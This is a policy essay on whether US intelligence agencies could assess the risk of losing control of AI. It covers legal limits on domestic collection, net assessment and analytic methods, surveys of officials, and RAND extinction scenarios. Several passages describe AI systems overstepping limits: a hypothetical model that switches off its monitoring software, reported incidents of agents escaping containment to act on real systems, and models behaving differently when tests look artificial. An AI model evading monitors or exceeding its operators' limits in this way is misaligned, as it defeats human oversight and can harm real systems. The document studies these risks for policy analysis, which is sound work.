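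Klippenstein says the agencies are "far from immune to threat inflation", which makes his argument stronger. If an organisation that tends to exaggerate dangers is calm about one, its judgement is more informative than the same judgement from an organisation that is usually optimistic.

His description fits most of the record. All three annual reports present AI mainly as giving existing adversaries better tools for surveillance, propaganda and war. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, read the 2026 report the same way and approve of its treatment of AI as a "force multiplier" for adversaries. They do so even though they criticise the agencies for understating threats, which is the opposite of Klippenstein's complaint about the wider debate.

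But this description is incomplete. Neither Gabbard's sentence about machines that violate Americans' interests autonomously nor McCallum's speech describes an existing threat that AI has magnified, and Klippenstein wrote six months after the first and eleven months after the second. Individual officials may also be more worried than the documents suggest. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership.

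A bigger problem is that the agencies' lack of alarm is informative only if they have studied the question. When they have investigated something and found little, the annual report can say so. The 2024 edition, for example, reports that most agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the unexplained illnesses among American officials often called Havana syndrome. It also notes that the agencies' levels of confidence varied and explains which early assumptions had turned out to be wrong. The 2026 edition states that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. None of the three AI passages contains a judgement that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or an account of evidence that analysts examined and found weak.

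The agencies may instead have written little about catastrophe because nobody had asked them to assess it, and the documents offer considerable support for this explanation. The annual report concentrates on "the most direct, serious threats" over roughly the next year. ODNI states in the prepared testimony that the 2026 assessment follows the priorities of the President's National Security Strategy. The agencies had received no public instruction to estimate loss of control, and all three reports predate NSPM-11's order to prioritise foreign AI.

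The agencies also investigated a possible laboratory accident after President Biden ordered them in 2021 to examine how the COVID-19 pandemic began. They disagreed, and the 2024 report sets out their positions. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory incident, and the CIA and one other agency could not decide.

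Still, a lack of instructions cannot fully explain what the report left out. Despite the report's focus on the coming year, the U.S. Intelligence Community forecast in 2026 that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also discussed a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has yet built. It could therefore have included a distant or speculative danger from AI. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares the report, included the lines about human control without any public request for them. Analysts might have left out more because they had no evidence, doubted that the subject was their responsibility, or judged it less pressing than missiles. The last reason would partly vindicate Klippenstein.

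The public documents are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the council says it can give policymakers more information in a classified setting. On balance, though, the documents support the tasking explanation better than Klippenstein's inference. The agencies have published a considered negative finding elsewhere in the same series of reports, but not one about AI. In their introduction to the 2026 technology chapter, they write that AI and quantum computing open up new risks, including domestic ones, that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". Analysts who had studied those risks and found them overblown would have had little reason to write that.

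## Can agencies built to watch foreign states assess domestic firms?

US law treats an American AI developer differently from a foreign one. Intelligence agencies can read what the American company publishes, use what it chooses to give them and investigate foreign spies who target it. They generally can't spy on the company to find out how dangerous its models are.

### What the law forbids and allows

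Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), foreign intelligence is information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or about international terrorism. Counterintelligence is protection against spying, sabotage and assassination by foreign actors, and against international terrorism. If an American company finds that its own model is hard to control, that finding falls under neither definition unless a foreign actor or a terrorist is involved.

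The Code also defines a wider term, "national intelligence". This covers intelligence from any source, gathered at home or abroad, that concerns more than one agency and involves threats to the United States or "any other matter" bearing on national or homeland security. A lawyer could argue that a dangerous domestic model qualifies. An opponent could reply that the definition only sorts material that is already intelligence, and that both kinds of intelligence listed in the Code concern foreign actors or terrorists. But under the Code, intelligence "includes" those two kinds, which leaves room for others. The Senate's proposal to limit national intelligence to foreign threats would settle the question against domestic assessments.

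The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), most recently amended in 2008, sets the main rules on collection. It gives special protection to "United States persons", which include companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore qualify, and so would the American subsidiary of a Chinese company free of state control. Agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. Those procedures must permit this for public information, information given with consent, and foreign intelligence or counterintelligence that concerns a company.

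The order sharply restricts covert methods. The FBI does most secret collection of foreign intelligence inside the country. Other agencies may do some when the information is significant, but not to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An ordinary American developer is neither, as the U.S. Code defines those terms for surveillance purposes. An intelligence officer who joins a company's staff must also tell the company about the connection to the agency, unless approved procedures allow otherwise and the agency's head finds the secrecy essential to a lawful purpose.

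The CIA has the tightest limits. Under the U.S. Code (2020), its director has no "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis*, part of a 1975 inquiry into the CIA's domestic activities, concluded that everything the agency does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. A CIA analyst could use an American test result to help interpret a Chinese model, but would struggle to justify studying the American model for its own sake.

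The FBI is also a police force, so it can pursue a company through the courts if it suspects a crime, but that power doesn't let it demand safety tests merely because a model might be dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security has a domestic mission, but its intelligence office may collect information only openly or from public sources. The same restriction applies to ODNI and the intelligence offices of the State, Treasury and Energy departments.

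These rules restrict covert collection much more clearly than they restrict analysis. If a company voluntarily shares its results, the remaining legal question is whether an agency's mission covers a purely domestic danger. That is arguable for ODNI and probably not true for the CIA.

### From a company's test to an analyst

Suppose an American company tests an unreleased model. It finds that the model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and that in a few runs the model switched off the software monitoring it. An intelligence analyst writing about frontier AI would want to know about both findings.

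The company could publish the results, and any agency could then use them. But the company would decide how much to publish and when, and it might publish nothing about a model it never released.

It could also give the results directly to an intelligence agency, perhaps through the partnerships that NSPM-11 calls for. According to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026), the CIA's new Office of Corporate Partnerships is the agency's single point of contact for industry and has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The results might not reach an analyst, because the contracts official or security specialist who receives them may have no reason to pass them on, or may have promised not to. Executive Order 12333 helps a little, because it lets one agency pass most kinds of information to another so that the second can decide whether the information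 is relevant.

A third possibility is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give it access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Commerce is not part of the intelligence community, but Executive Order 12333 requires the head of every department to give the Director of National Intelligence access to information relevant to national security, unless the law, the President or the Attorney General excludes it. The Director can also ask departments outside the intelligence community to collect or analyse information. CAISI's results might still not reach the Director if a trade secrets law applied or officials felt bound by a promise of confidentiality.

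The think tank CNAS (2021) proposed adding the Commerce Department to the intelligence community, partly to improve the government's analysis of technology. Information that companies share with Commerce would then reach intelligence analysts more directly, but companies might share less, because they may trust a standards body more than an intelligence agency.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) would let the company volunteer the model for government testing before release. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, so an intelligence agency would be involved from the start. However, the order's tests concern cyber capabilities, so they might reveal the break-in but not the disabled monitoring. Nondisclosure terms could also keep either result from other analysts.

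The last way an analyst could learn about an American model is through foreign espionage. If a Chinese agency stole the results, the FBI could investigate the theft, and the NSA might intercept Chinese officials discussing what they had obtained. But the FBI's file might describe the theft and leave out the model's behaviour, and an agency might remove the company's name before sharing an intercepted conversation.

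Executive Order 12333 also lets agencies keep and share information needed to protect anyone's safety. An employee's warning about an immediate danger could qualify, but the provision gives agencies no extra power to obtain such information secretly. In practice, an analyst will see the test results only if the company or one of its employees discloses them, or if a foreign government obtains them.

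### Why a judgement of Chinese AI needs the American side

Even an analyst who cares only about China needs information about American companies to judge who is ahead. This kind of comparison is called a net assessment, and the Pentagon has made them for decades. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, compares the term to net profit, which is revenue minus costs.

*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) defines net assessment as a comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking study of long-term competition between states. Assessors examine trends over many years, how each side plans to use its forces, and where each has an advantage. They then explore how the balance could change over the next 20 to 25 years, often through war games. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, wanted these studies to diagnose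 problems without recommending what to do, a separation that intelligence analysts would recognise.

A comparison can go badly wrong if a crucial fact about one side is missing. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) describes how RAND Corporation analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat in the 1950s. The engines of Soviet long-range bombers were so unreliable that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. A small number of intelligence officials knew this but could not tell RAND for security reasons, and Pentagon readers of RAND's reports did not know that anything was missing. In a comparison of AI capabilities, the missing fact could just as easily be about an American model as a foreign one.

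Suppose US agencies discover that an unreleased Chinese model can usually complete software jobs that would take a skilled engineer 16 hours, while the best public American model can manage only 8-hour jobs. If the length of job the best models can complete doubles every four months, the Chinese model is four months ahead of the public American one. To judge whether China leads overall, the agencies would also need to know what American companies' unreleased models can do.

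| | If unreleased US models are no better than public ones | If the best unreleased US model can do 64-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the Chinese model | Four months ahead | Two doublings, or eight months, behind |
| Likely conclusion about policy | Export controls have not preserved an American lead | The lead remains, and theft is the main danger to it |
| Likely conclusion about risk | The most capable system is in China, beyond the reach of US testers | A more capable system is already inside an American company |

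The agencies' information about China is the same in both columns, so even if it were perfect, it couldn't show them which column is right. The 2026 threat assessment's claim that other countries were eroding American advantages requires comparing those countries with the United States. Its description of China as the most capable competitor depends less on that comparison, because it mainly ranks America's rivals against one another.

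The choice of measure can also change the answer. In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's ability to invent technology from its ability to spread it through the economy. He argued that China was far from being a science and technology superpower by the second measure. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the United States with strengths in talent, research and chips, and China with excellence in commercial applications.

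Outsiders can even attach a confidence level to such comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Washington think tank SCSP, rates leadership in AI as "contested" with moderate confidence. These studies cover both countries, but they can't fully account for models that companies have kept secret.

Even inside the Pentagon, net assessors have had trouble getting information about their own side. Skypek notes that the armed services were not always eager to give a civilian office studies that criticised American readiness. AI companies have both reputations and commercial secrets to protect, and unlike the armed services, they don't answer to the Secretary of Defense.

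The Pentagon has also weakened the Office of Net Assessment, which has the most experience of this work. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the office's classified studies looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025 but asked for a plan to rebuild it in another form. Four months later, the AI Action Plan called for net assessments of AI adoption. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. A June 2026 Department of Defense (2026) list of senior posts includes "Net Assessment" among those that are former or disestablished.

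### Who could judge a training run?

If agencies did get the information, they would need experts to interpret it. To judge a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, an expert has to estimate what a developer could achieve with a given number of chips, amount of data and set of methods. The expert must also be able to tell whether a strange test result reflects a flaw in the test or a real danger. Most people who have done this recently with frontier models work for the companies that build them.

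Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and the most senior cyber analyst on the National Intelligence Council. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, he and Horowitz write that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Nguyen wants the government to build its own means of checking AI, including independent evaluation, a test range, and the staff and computing power to run them. He is concerned with whether agencies can trust the AI they use, but assessing someone else's model requires many of the same skills.

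The agencies do have some expertise. The NSA has its AI Security Center, and Executive Order 12333 makes the Energy Department responsible for giving the rest of the intelligence community scientific and technical help. Collins reports that the NSA also plans a new mission centre for AI, which should be fully operating in January 2027. But few of an agency's AI specialists may study the dangers of frontier models. The CIA's recent reorganisation, for example, is mainly meant to give its own staff better AI tools.

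Pay makes hiring harder. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, partly in shares. Recruits who kept their shares could run into conflict-of-interest rules, which generally bar officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Security clearances require months of background checks and normally go only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers. Experts who get a clearance can no longer discuss some of their work with former colleagues, which makes it harder to keep up with a fast-changing field.

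In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities for technical AI staff. It also gave the government's personnel office until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government, who could help with national security problems as needed. A reserve would let agencies consult people who would not take a full-time government job. But many of the best candidates work for the companies under assessment or for their competitors. They could help design tests or explain a training method, but they should not make the final judgment on a model that their employer built or competes with.

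The agencies wouldn't need to match a company's research staff to produce something useful. According to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), the Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, yet in the 1990s it foresaw China's military challenge when few others in Washington were thinking about it. Bracken tells a similar story about the strategist Herman Kahn, who told the Pentagon in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. Kahn explained that he had put two junior people on the problem for a couple of days, and that this was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

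A few good analysts could make progress on a neglected question about AI without running any experiments. For instance, they could work out what evidence would show that a foreign developer was losing control of a model. But to judge whether a particular model was dangerous, they would still depend on people who could test it.

### The civil-liberties objection

Many Americans would object to intelligence agencies studying American companies at all. Limits on domestic intelligence became much stricter after investigators in the 1970s exposed abuses such as the CIA's opening of private mail. AI companies are especially sensitive because they hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people. An agency might first request test results and later request the names of users who asked about weapons, or of employees who complained to journalists.

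NSPM-11 prohibits unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but critics doubt how much this protects anyone. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC is criticising how agencies use AI, not how they assess companies, but some of the same agencies would hold the companies' information. Nguyen points out that nobody has settled who decides what counts as lawful, and argues that Congress should set the limits. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questions whether people will trust this White House to follow its own rules.

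Companies may also not be free to refuse. As Nguyen and Horowitz recount, Anthropic would not drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that sells to the government might therefore hand over test results for fear of losing business.

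Supporters of assessment could reply that published rules for voluntary cooperation would answer much of the objection. The rules could allow agencies to ask companies for model tests and reports of security breaches, but not for users' conversations or staff records. They could forbid officials to punish a company for refusing or to use test results in contract decisions, and require agencies to delete the information after a fixed period. An inspector general could check that agencies complied.

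Under Executive Order 12333, new procedures need the Attorney General's approval and go to the two congressional intelligence committees. The order doesn't require agencies to publish them, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Congress could pass a law that requires publication and creates such rights. This would address fears of secret surveillance better than fears of pressure to share information, since a company would find it hard to prove that it had lost a contract for refusing.

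Voluntary participation would also make the assessments less accurate. A company with alarming results has the strongest reason to withhold them, so an assessment based on what companies volunteer could be too reassuring. Analysts would need to state which companies took part and lower their confidence if an important one did not.

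## Can intelligence methods judge a risk that has no adversary behind it?

Intelligence analysts usually judge a threat by asking what an actor can do and what it wants to do. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to destroy many American cities, but American analysts do not treat it as a threat, because it has no wish to attack. A small militant group may want to kill thousands of people but lack the means. Analysts sometimes write this as threat = capability × intent, which is zero if either factor is zero.

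The formula that multiplies capability by intent to measure threat gives the wrong answer when applied literally to loss of control of AI. Nobody is planning the event, so intent is zero, and the threat comes out as zero however capable AI systems become. To assess a hazard with no adversary behind it, analysts need a substitute for intent.

### What could replace intent?

The nearest substitute for an adversary's intent is propensity, meaning how often a system behaves in a particular unwanted way under particular conditions. Analysts would also have to consider the controls around the system, such as what it can reach, who monitors it and whether they can stop it. A capable model that often exceeds its limits may do little harm on an isolated computer, while one that rarely does could be dangerous if it runs a power company's network.

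A government's intentions leave traces that spies can collect from orders, budgets and private conversations. Testers have to run a model many times or study its internal workings to learn its propensities, and they can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model exceeds its limits in one task out of 10,000. A tester who runs 500 tasks has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but customers who run a million tasks a day would trigger about 100 cases. The model may also behave differently when a test looks artificial, and its behaviour may change in the next version. An analyst who has studied China's leaders for years can still use most of that knowledge next year, but knowledge of a particular model goes out of date much faster.

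Human intent still matters at some points. A developer may choose to release a system despite bad test results, or to hide an accident, and intelligence agencies can use their usual methods to study such choices by foreign developers.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published on 31 August, discusses sabotage, disinformation and other hostile acts short of war. It recommends that analysts look for patterns across many small acts and require less proof of what a foreign government intends. The committee was thinking of hostile states, but looking for patterns in small incidents would suit AI too.

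### What counts as evidence?

Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from technical evaluations, incident reports and developers' disclosures. Evaluations only show how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of, while incident reports describe what happened in real use.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) discusses several incidents, made public in July and August 2026, in which models working with some autonomy got past the boundaries meant to contain them and acted against real systems. The models came from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. The incidents show that such behaviour is possible outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. Outsiders don't know how many similar runs ended without trouble, and a company that looks harder for problems will probably report more of them.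 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also note that the companies' and testers' reports differed in detail and rigour, and they ask what the test instructions had said.

Intelligence agencies do have a relevant skill in judging sources. An analyst who reads an informant's report asks how the informant could know, what the informant stands to gain and how often earlier reports were right. The same questions apply to an AI company, which knows its model better than anyone else but may play down a danger to protect sales, or exaggerate one to make the product seem powerful. But an analyst who asks these questions may still be unable to check the company's claims. Cybersecurity Dive identifies the government's inability to verify frontier laboratories' claims as a key finding of the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

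### Competing hypotheses, probabilities and dissent

In an analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list the plausible explanations for something and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. They give the most weight to evidence that would be surprising if an explanation were true, because evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help them choose between them.

Suppose a model breaks into an outside company's network during a test. The testers may have set up the test badly, the model may tend to exceed its limits when pursuing a task, or an outsider may have tampered with the model. The break-in alone fits all three explanations, so analysts would need the logs, the instructions and the results of repeating the test with correct settings. They should also consider that more than one explanation may be true. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its testers had told Claude models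 they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The method would help most after an incident, when officials might be too quick to blame either a foreign hacker or the AI system. It's less useful for forecasting. Analysts would expect good test behaviour both from a safe model and from one that behaves well only in tests, so more such results may not favour either explanation. The list of explanations is also more likely to omit the correct one when the event has never happened before.

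Stating a probability forces analysts to say exactly what they are forecasting and by when, which can be hard even for an ordinary political event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 three days earlier, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this restricted an "initial" release. They could also disagree about whether an export control counts as a safety measure.

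The larger difficulty is checking the probability estimate. If a forecaster makes hundreds of predictions at 10 per cent, anyone can see whether about a tenth of them come true. An estimate for a catastrophe that happens at most once cannot be tested this way. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the RAND Corporation, assessed AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Scientists can use craters and volcanic deposits to estimate roughly how often large impacts and eruptions occur, but advanced AI has no comparable history.

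A recorded dissent adds most when the dissenting agency has different evidence or expertise. If every agency relied on the same few company reports, their agreement would add little to one agency's judgement, and a dissent might show only that some analysts are more pessimistic than others. In a useful dissent on AI, the agency would identify the step in the argument it rejects and say what evidence would change its mind.

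### An illustrative key judgement

The text below is invented. It uses the agencies' probability scale and, as their rules require, puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences.

> *This is an illustration, not a real assessment.* Between January 2027 and December 2031, it is very unlikely (5–20 per cent) that an AI system anywhere in the world will both keep operating for more than 72 hours after its operators try to stop it and cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. We have low confidence in this judgement because we know of no such event and depend on developers for most of our evidence. Over the same period, it is almost certain (95–99 per cent) that AI systems will again exceed their operators' limits and act against real computer systems. We have high confidence in this judgement because several developers have already reported such cases. Agency A considers the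 first event unlikely (20–45 per cent) because it expects companies to give AI systems wide access before they can reliably stop them. Agency B holds that the evidence does not support any number and would report only which warning signs have appeared.

For the first event to happen, a system has to exceed its limits, its operators have to fail to stop it for 72 hours, and serious harm has to follow. AI systems have already exceeded their limits, so the probability of this happening again within five years is close to 1. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that operators will then fail to stop at least one such system, and a 30 per cent chance that such a failure will lead to serious harm. The overall probability is about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on the official scale.

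If the analysts set both probabilities at 10 per cent, the answer falls to 1 per cent, or "almost no chance". If they set both at 60 per cent, it rises to 36 per cent, which is still "unlikely". The public evidence does not clearly rule out any of these inputs.

| Part of the judgement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI systems exceed their limits | Reported incidents |
| Operators fail to stop one for 72 hours | Limited tests, and assumptions about future systems and controls |
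| The failure causes mass harm | Scenarios, with no precedent |
| "Very unlikely" | Analysts' opinion about the two steps above |
| Low confidence | Known gaps in the evidence |
| Dates and thresholds | Choices that make the judgement checkable |

The overall probability is therefore the weakest part of the judgement. Breaking it into steps is more useful, because a policymaker can then see that research on whether operators can stop a system would narrow the range more than another report of a model exceeding its limits.

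### Scenarios without probabilities

Another approach is to ask what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, without estimating how likely it is. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes such a study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. They considered only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, which removed intent from the problem.

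The team examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
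- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

The researchers could not rule out extinction, but found that it would be extremely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident. An AI system would need an objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to win people's help while hiding what it was doing and to keep operating without human support. An intelligence agency could watch for signs of each of these without estimating the probability of extinction.

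The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, argues that the RAND study left out the most important route. An AI system that had already taken control of society could kill people by simple means, without hurrying. This is a serious objection, since the RAND scenarios are hard to carry out partly because people would resist and hide.

The study is also a poor guide to loss of control in general because the team used extinction as its threshold. An AI system that started a nuclear war would not meet that threshold if some people survived, but any government would want warning of it.

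RAND researchers have also run exercises built around a "robot insurgency" scenario to find out what officials would need in a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Participants gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. These needs do not depend on anyone believing the scenario is probable.

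### The 2026 survey of officials

The best-known numbers on American national security specialists' views of loss of control come from a survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in September 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people completed it.

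Of these, 87 per cent were current or former US government employees. Only about a fifth of those employees, or about 20 people, had worked in the intelligence community.

The main question, as the researchers paraphrase it, was how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, a range as wide as the one Sherman Kent found when he asked his colleagues what they meant by "a serious possibility".

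Part of this spread may come from the question's wording, since "outside human control" could mean a software agent that escapes for an hour or a permanent loss of human power. On the loosest reading, the event had already happened by the time the researchers published. Other answers suggest that many respondents did not have a catastrophe in mind. Only 26 per cent gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

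The finding that most experts think the risk of catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept also rests on few responses. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both relevant questions, and 34 of them (61 per cent) held that view.

The survey is good evidence of what some well-informed people believe, but it isn't an intelligence judgement. The respondents did not work from a shared body of evidence, review its sources or defend their numbers line by line against other agencies' objections. No agency is responsible for the median, and respondents may have had quite different reasons for their answers. The researchers warn that their recruitment method probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue.

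A formal estimate would let readers see how the analysts had reached their number, though the number would not necessarily be more accurate. The survey's findings on warning signs may be more useful. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and 39 per cent were sceptical. In written comments, respondents also pointed out that the government had no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. An agency could work on both problems without first settling how likely disaster is.

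### Who wants a formal estimate?

Public calls for a national intelligence estimate on loss of control are hard to find. Ben Buchanan, whom Defense One identifies as the Biden White House's special adviser for AI, has come close to arguing for one. In testimony quoted in the House Intelligence Committee's August review, he recalled the 9/11 Commission's finding of a "failure of imagination". The government had not taken seriously a threat outside its existing categories and had not connected information held in different places. Buchanan said AI posed "a similar kind of challenge", because it was advancing faster than institutions were adapting and "the most important data points" came from private companies.

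Loss of control fits that description well, since it falls outside the usual categories and companies hold most of the evidence. But Buchanan did not ask for an estimate in the quoted passage, and the committee used his testimony to argue instead that policymakers and agencies must move faster against adversaries who use AI, and that the agencies should adopt more advanced AI themselves. The analogy is also limited because the 9/11 attackers had a plan that better intelligence work might have uncovered, whereas an AI accident may have no plan behind it.

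The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* (2025) recommends more collection and analysis of foreign technology. In their foreword to the 2026 survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, call for much more capacity to test AI systems. They think tests could settle whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

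RAND's commentary *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most severe forms those events might take. This is a general argument for an intelligence estimate, which could at least make officials consider a severe case before it happened.

Critics can reply that an estimate would lend official authority to guesswork. Newspapers would report a figure of 9 per cent from the National Intelligence Council as a finding of America's spy agencies, probably without the words "low confidence", whereas the same figure from a think tank is plainly an opinion. Mistaken estimates can affect important decisions, as the forecast of a long war in Kuwait did when senators voted in 1991. Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of extinction by 2100, which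 often range from 0 to 10 per cent, were much use for policy. Some of the survey's respondents rejected artificial general intelligence as a basis for policy and accused companies of manipulating its definition to attract investment.

This objection is strong against a single probability of catastrophe but much weaker against forecasts of smaller events that analysts can check, such as whether a developer will report by the end of 2027 that an AI agent kept running for a day after someone tried to shut it down. Over several years, such forecasts would give the agencies a track record that readers could inspect. A poor record would be a clear reason to distrust the agencies' forecasts of catastrophe, although a good one would not prove that they could forecast a catastrophe.

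## What happened when agencies assessed climate change?

Climate change is the closest precedent for asking intelligence agencies to assess a danger that nobody intends. US agencies have worked on it, with interruptions, since 1992. They first opened secret archives to scientists and later wrote two joint assessments of their own, but the 2025 annual threat assessment left out climate change.

### Scientists with security clearances

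In 1990 Al Gore, then a senator, asked the CIA and the office that runs American spy satellites to consider releasing environmental information from their archives. The Cold War was ending, and the CIA was looking for new work. In 1992 it brought in about 70 environmental scientists, who received high-level security clearances and later took the name MEDEA. *The MEDEA Program* is an insider account by Baker, one of the scientists, and Zall, the CIA officer who brought them in.

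The agencies had data scientists could not get anywhere else. Civilian Landsat satellites began photographing the Earth in 1972, but spy satellites had been doing so since 1960. In 1995 President Clinton released more than 800,000 of the early images, which extended the public record back by 12 years. The Navy released sonar measurements its submarines had made under the Arctic ice. These helped researchers show that the ice had thinned from an average of 3.64 metres in 1980 to 1.89 metres in 2008. MEDEA also arranged a data exchange with Russia, which held 85 per cent of the world's observations of the Arctic Ocean.

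Much of the secret imagery was useless for science because it showed military targets. The oceanographer Walter Munk told Zall that he needed pictures of the oceans, and the agencies took about 1,800 new images for the group. They also began photographing fixed sites repeatedly to record change. The government ended MEDEA in 2001, but nobody cancelled the satellites' instructions for the Arctic sites, so thousands of new pictures were waiting when the programme restarted in 2008. The CIA closed it for good in 2015. According to Defense One's *CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program* (2015), this came days after President Obama called climate change an "indisputable" threat to national security.

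MEDEA's scientists used the agencies' data to study the Earth. Nobody had yet asked intelligence analysts what climate change meant for American security.

### The 2008 assessment

The US assessment of climate change began with a routine review of intelligence priorities in 2006. In 2007 members of Congress drafted a requirement for an estimate, and the National Intelligence Council upgraded its study to a national intelligence assessment, a joint judgement by all the agencies. Thomas Fingar, the council's chairman, presented an unclassified summary to two House committees on 25 June 2008.

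The agencies did no climate research, so they borrowed it. Fingar (2008), in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, and the hearing transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (2010), describe four stages:

1. The council adopted the mid-range projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.
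2. Two outside research groups worked out what those projections meant for water supplies, exposure to rising seas and general vulnerability in about 60 countries.
3. Specialists on each country and region judged how well governments there could cope.
4. The agencies judged how all this would affect American security up to 2030.

Fingar's team chose the IPCC report because the US government had reviewed it and scientists around the world respected it. Choosing 2030 also made it safer to rely on the report. Scientists expected the changes projected for that year to occur even if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide immediately, so the analysts did not have to guess which climate policies governments would adopt.

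The agencies judged that climate change would have "wide-ranging implications" for US security over the next 20 years. Climate change alone was unlikely to make any state collapse before 2030, but it would worsen poverty, social tension and weak government. It might also contribute to conflict over water, more likely within countries than between them. Sub-Saharan Africa was the most vulnerable region. The United States would probably gain slightly overall from better harvests, although storms threatened coastal military bases, refineries and two dozen nuclear facilities.

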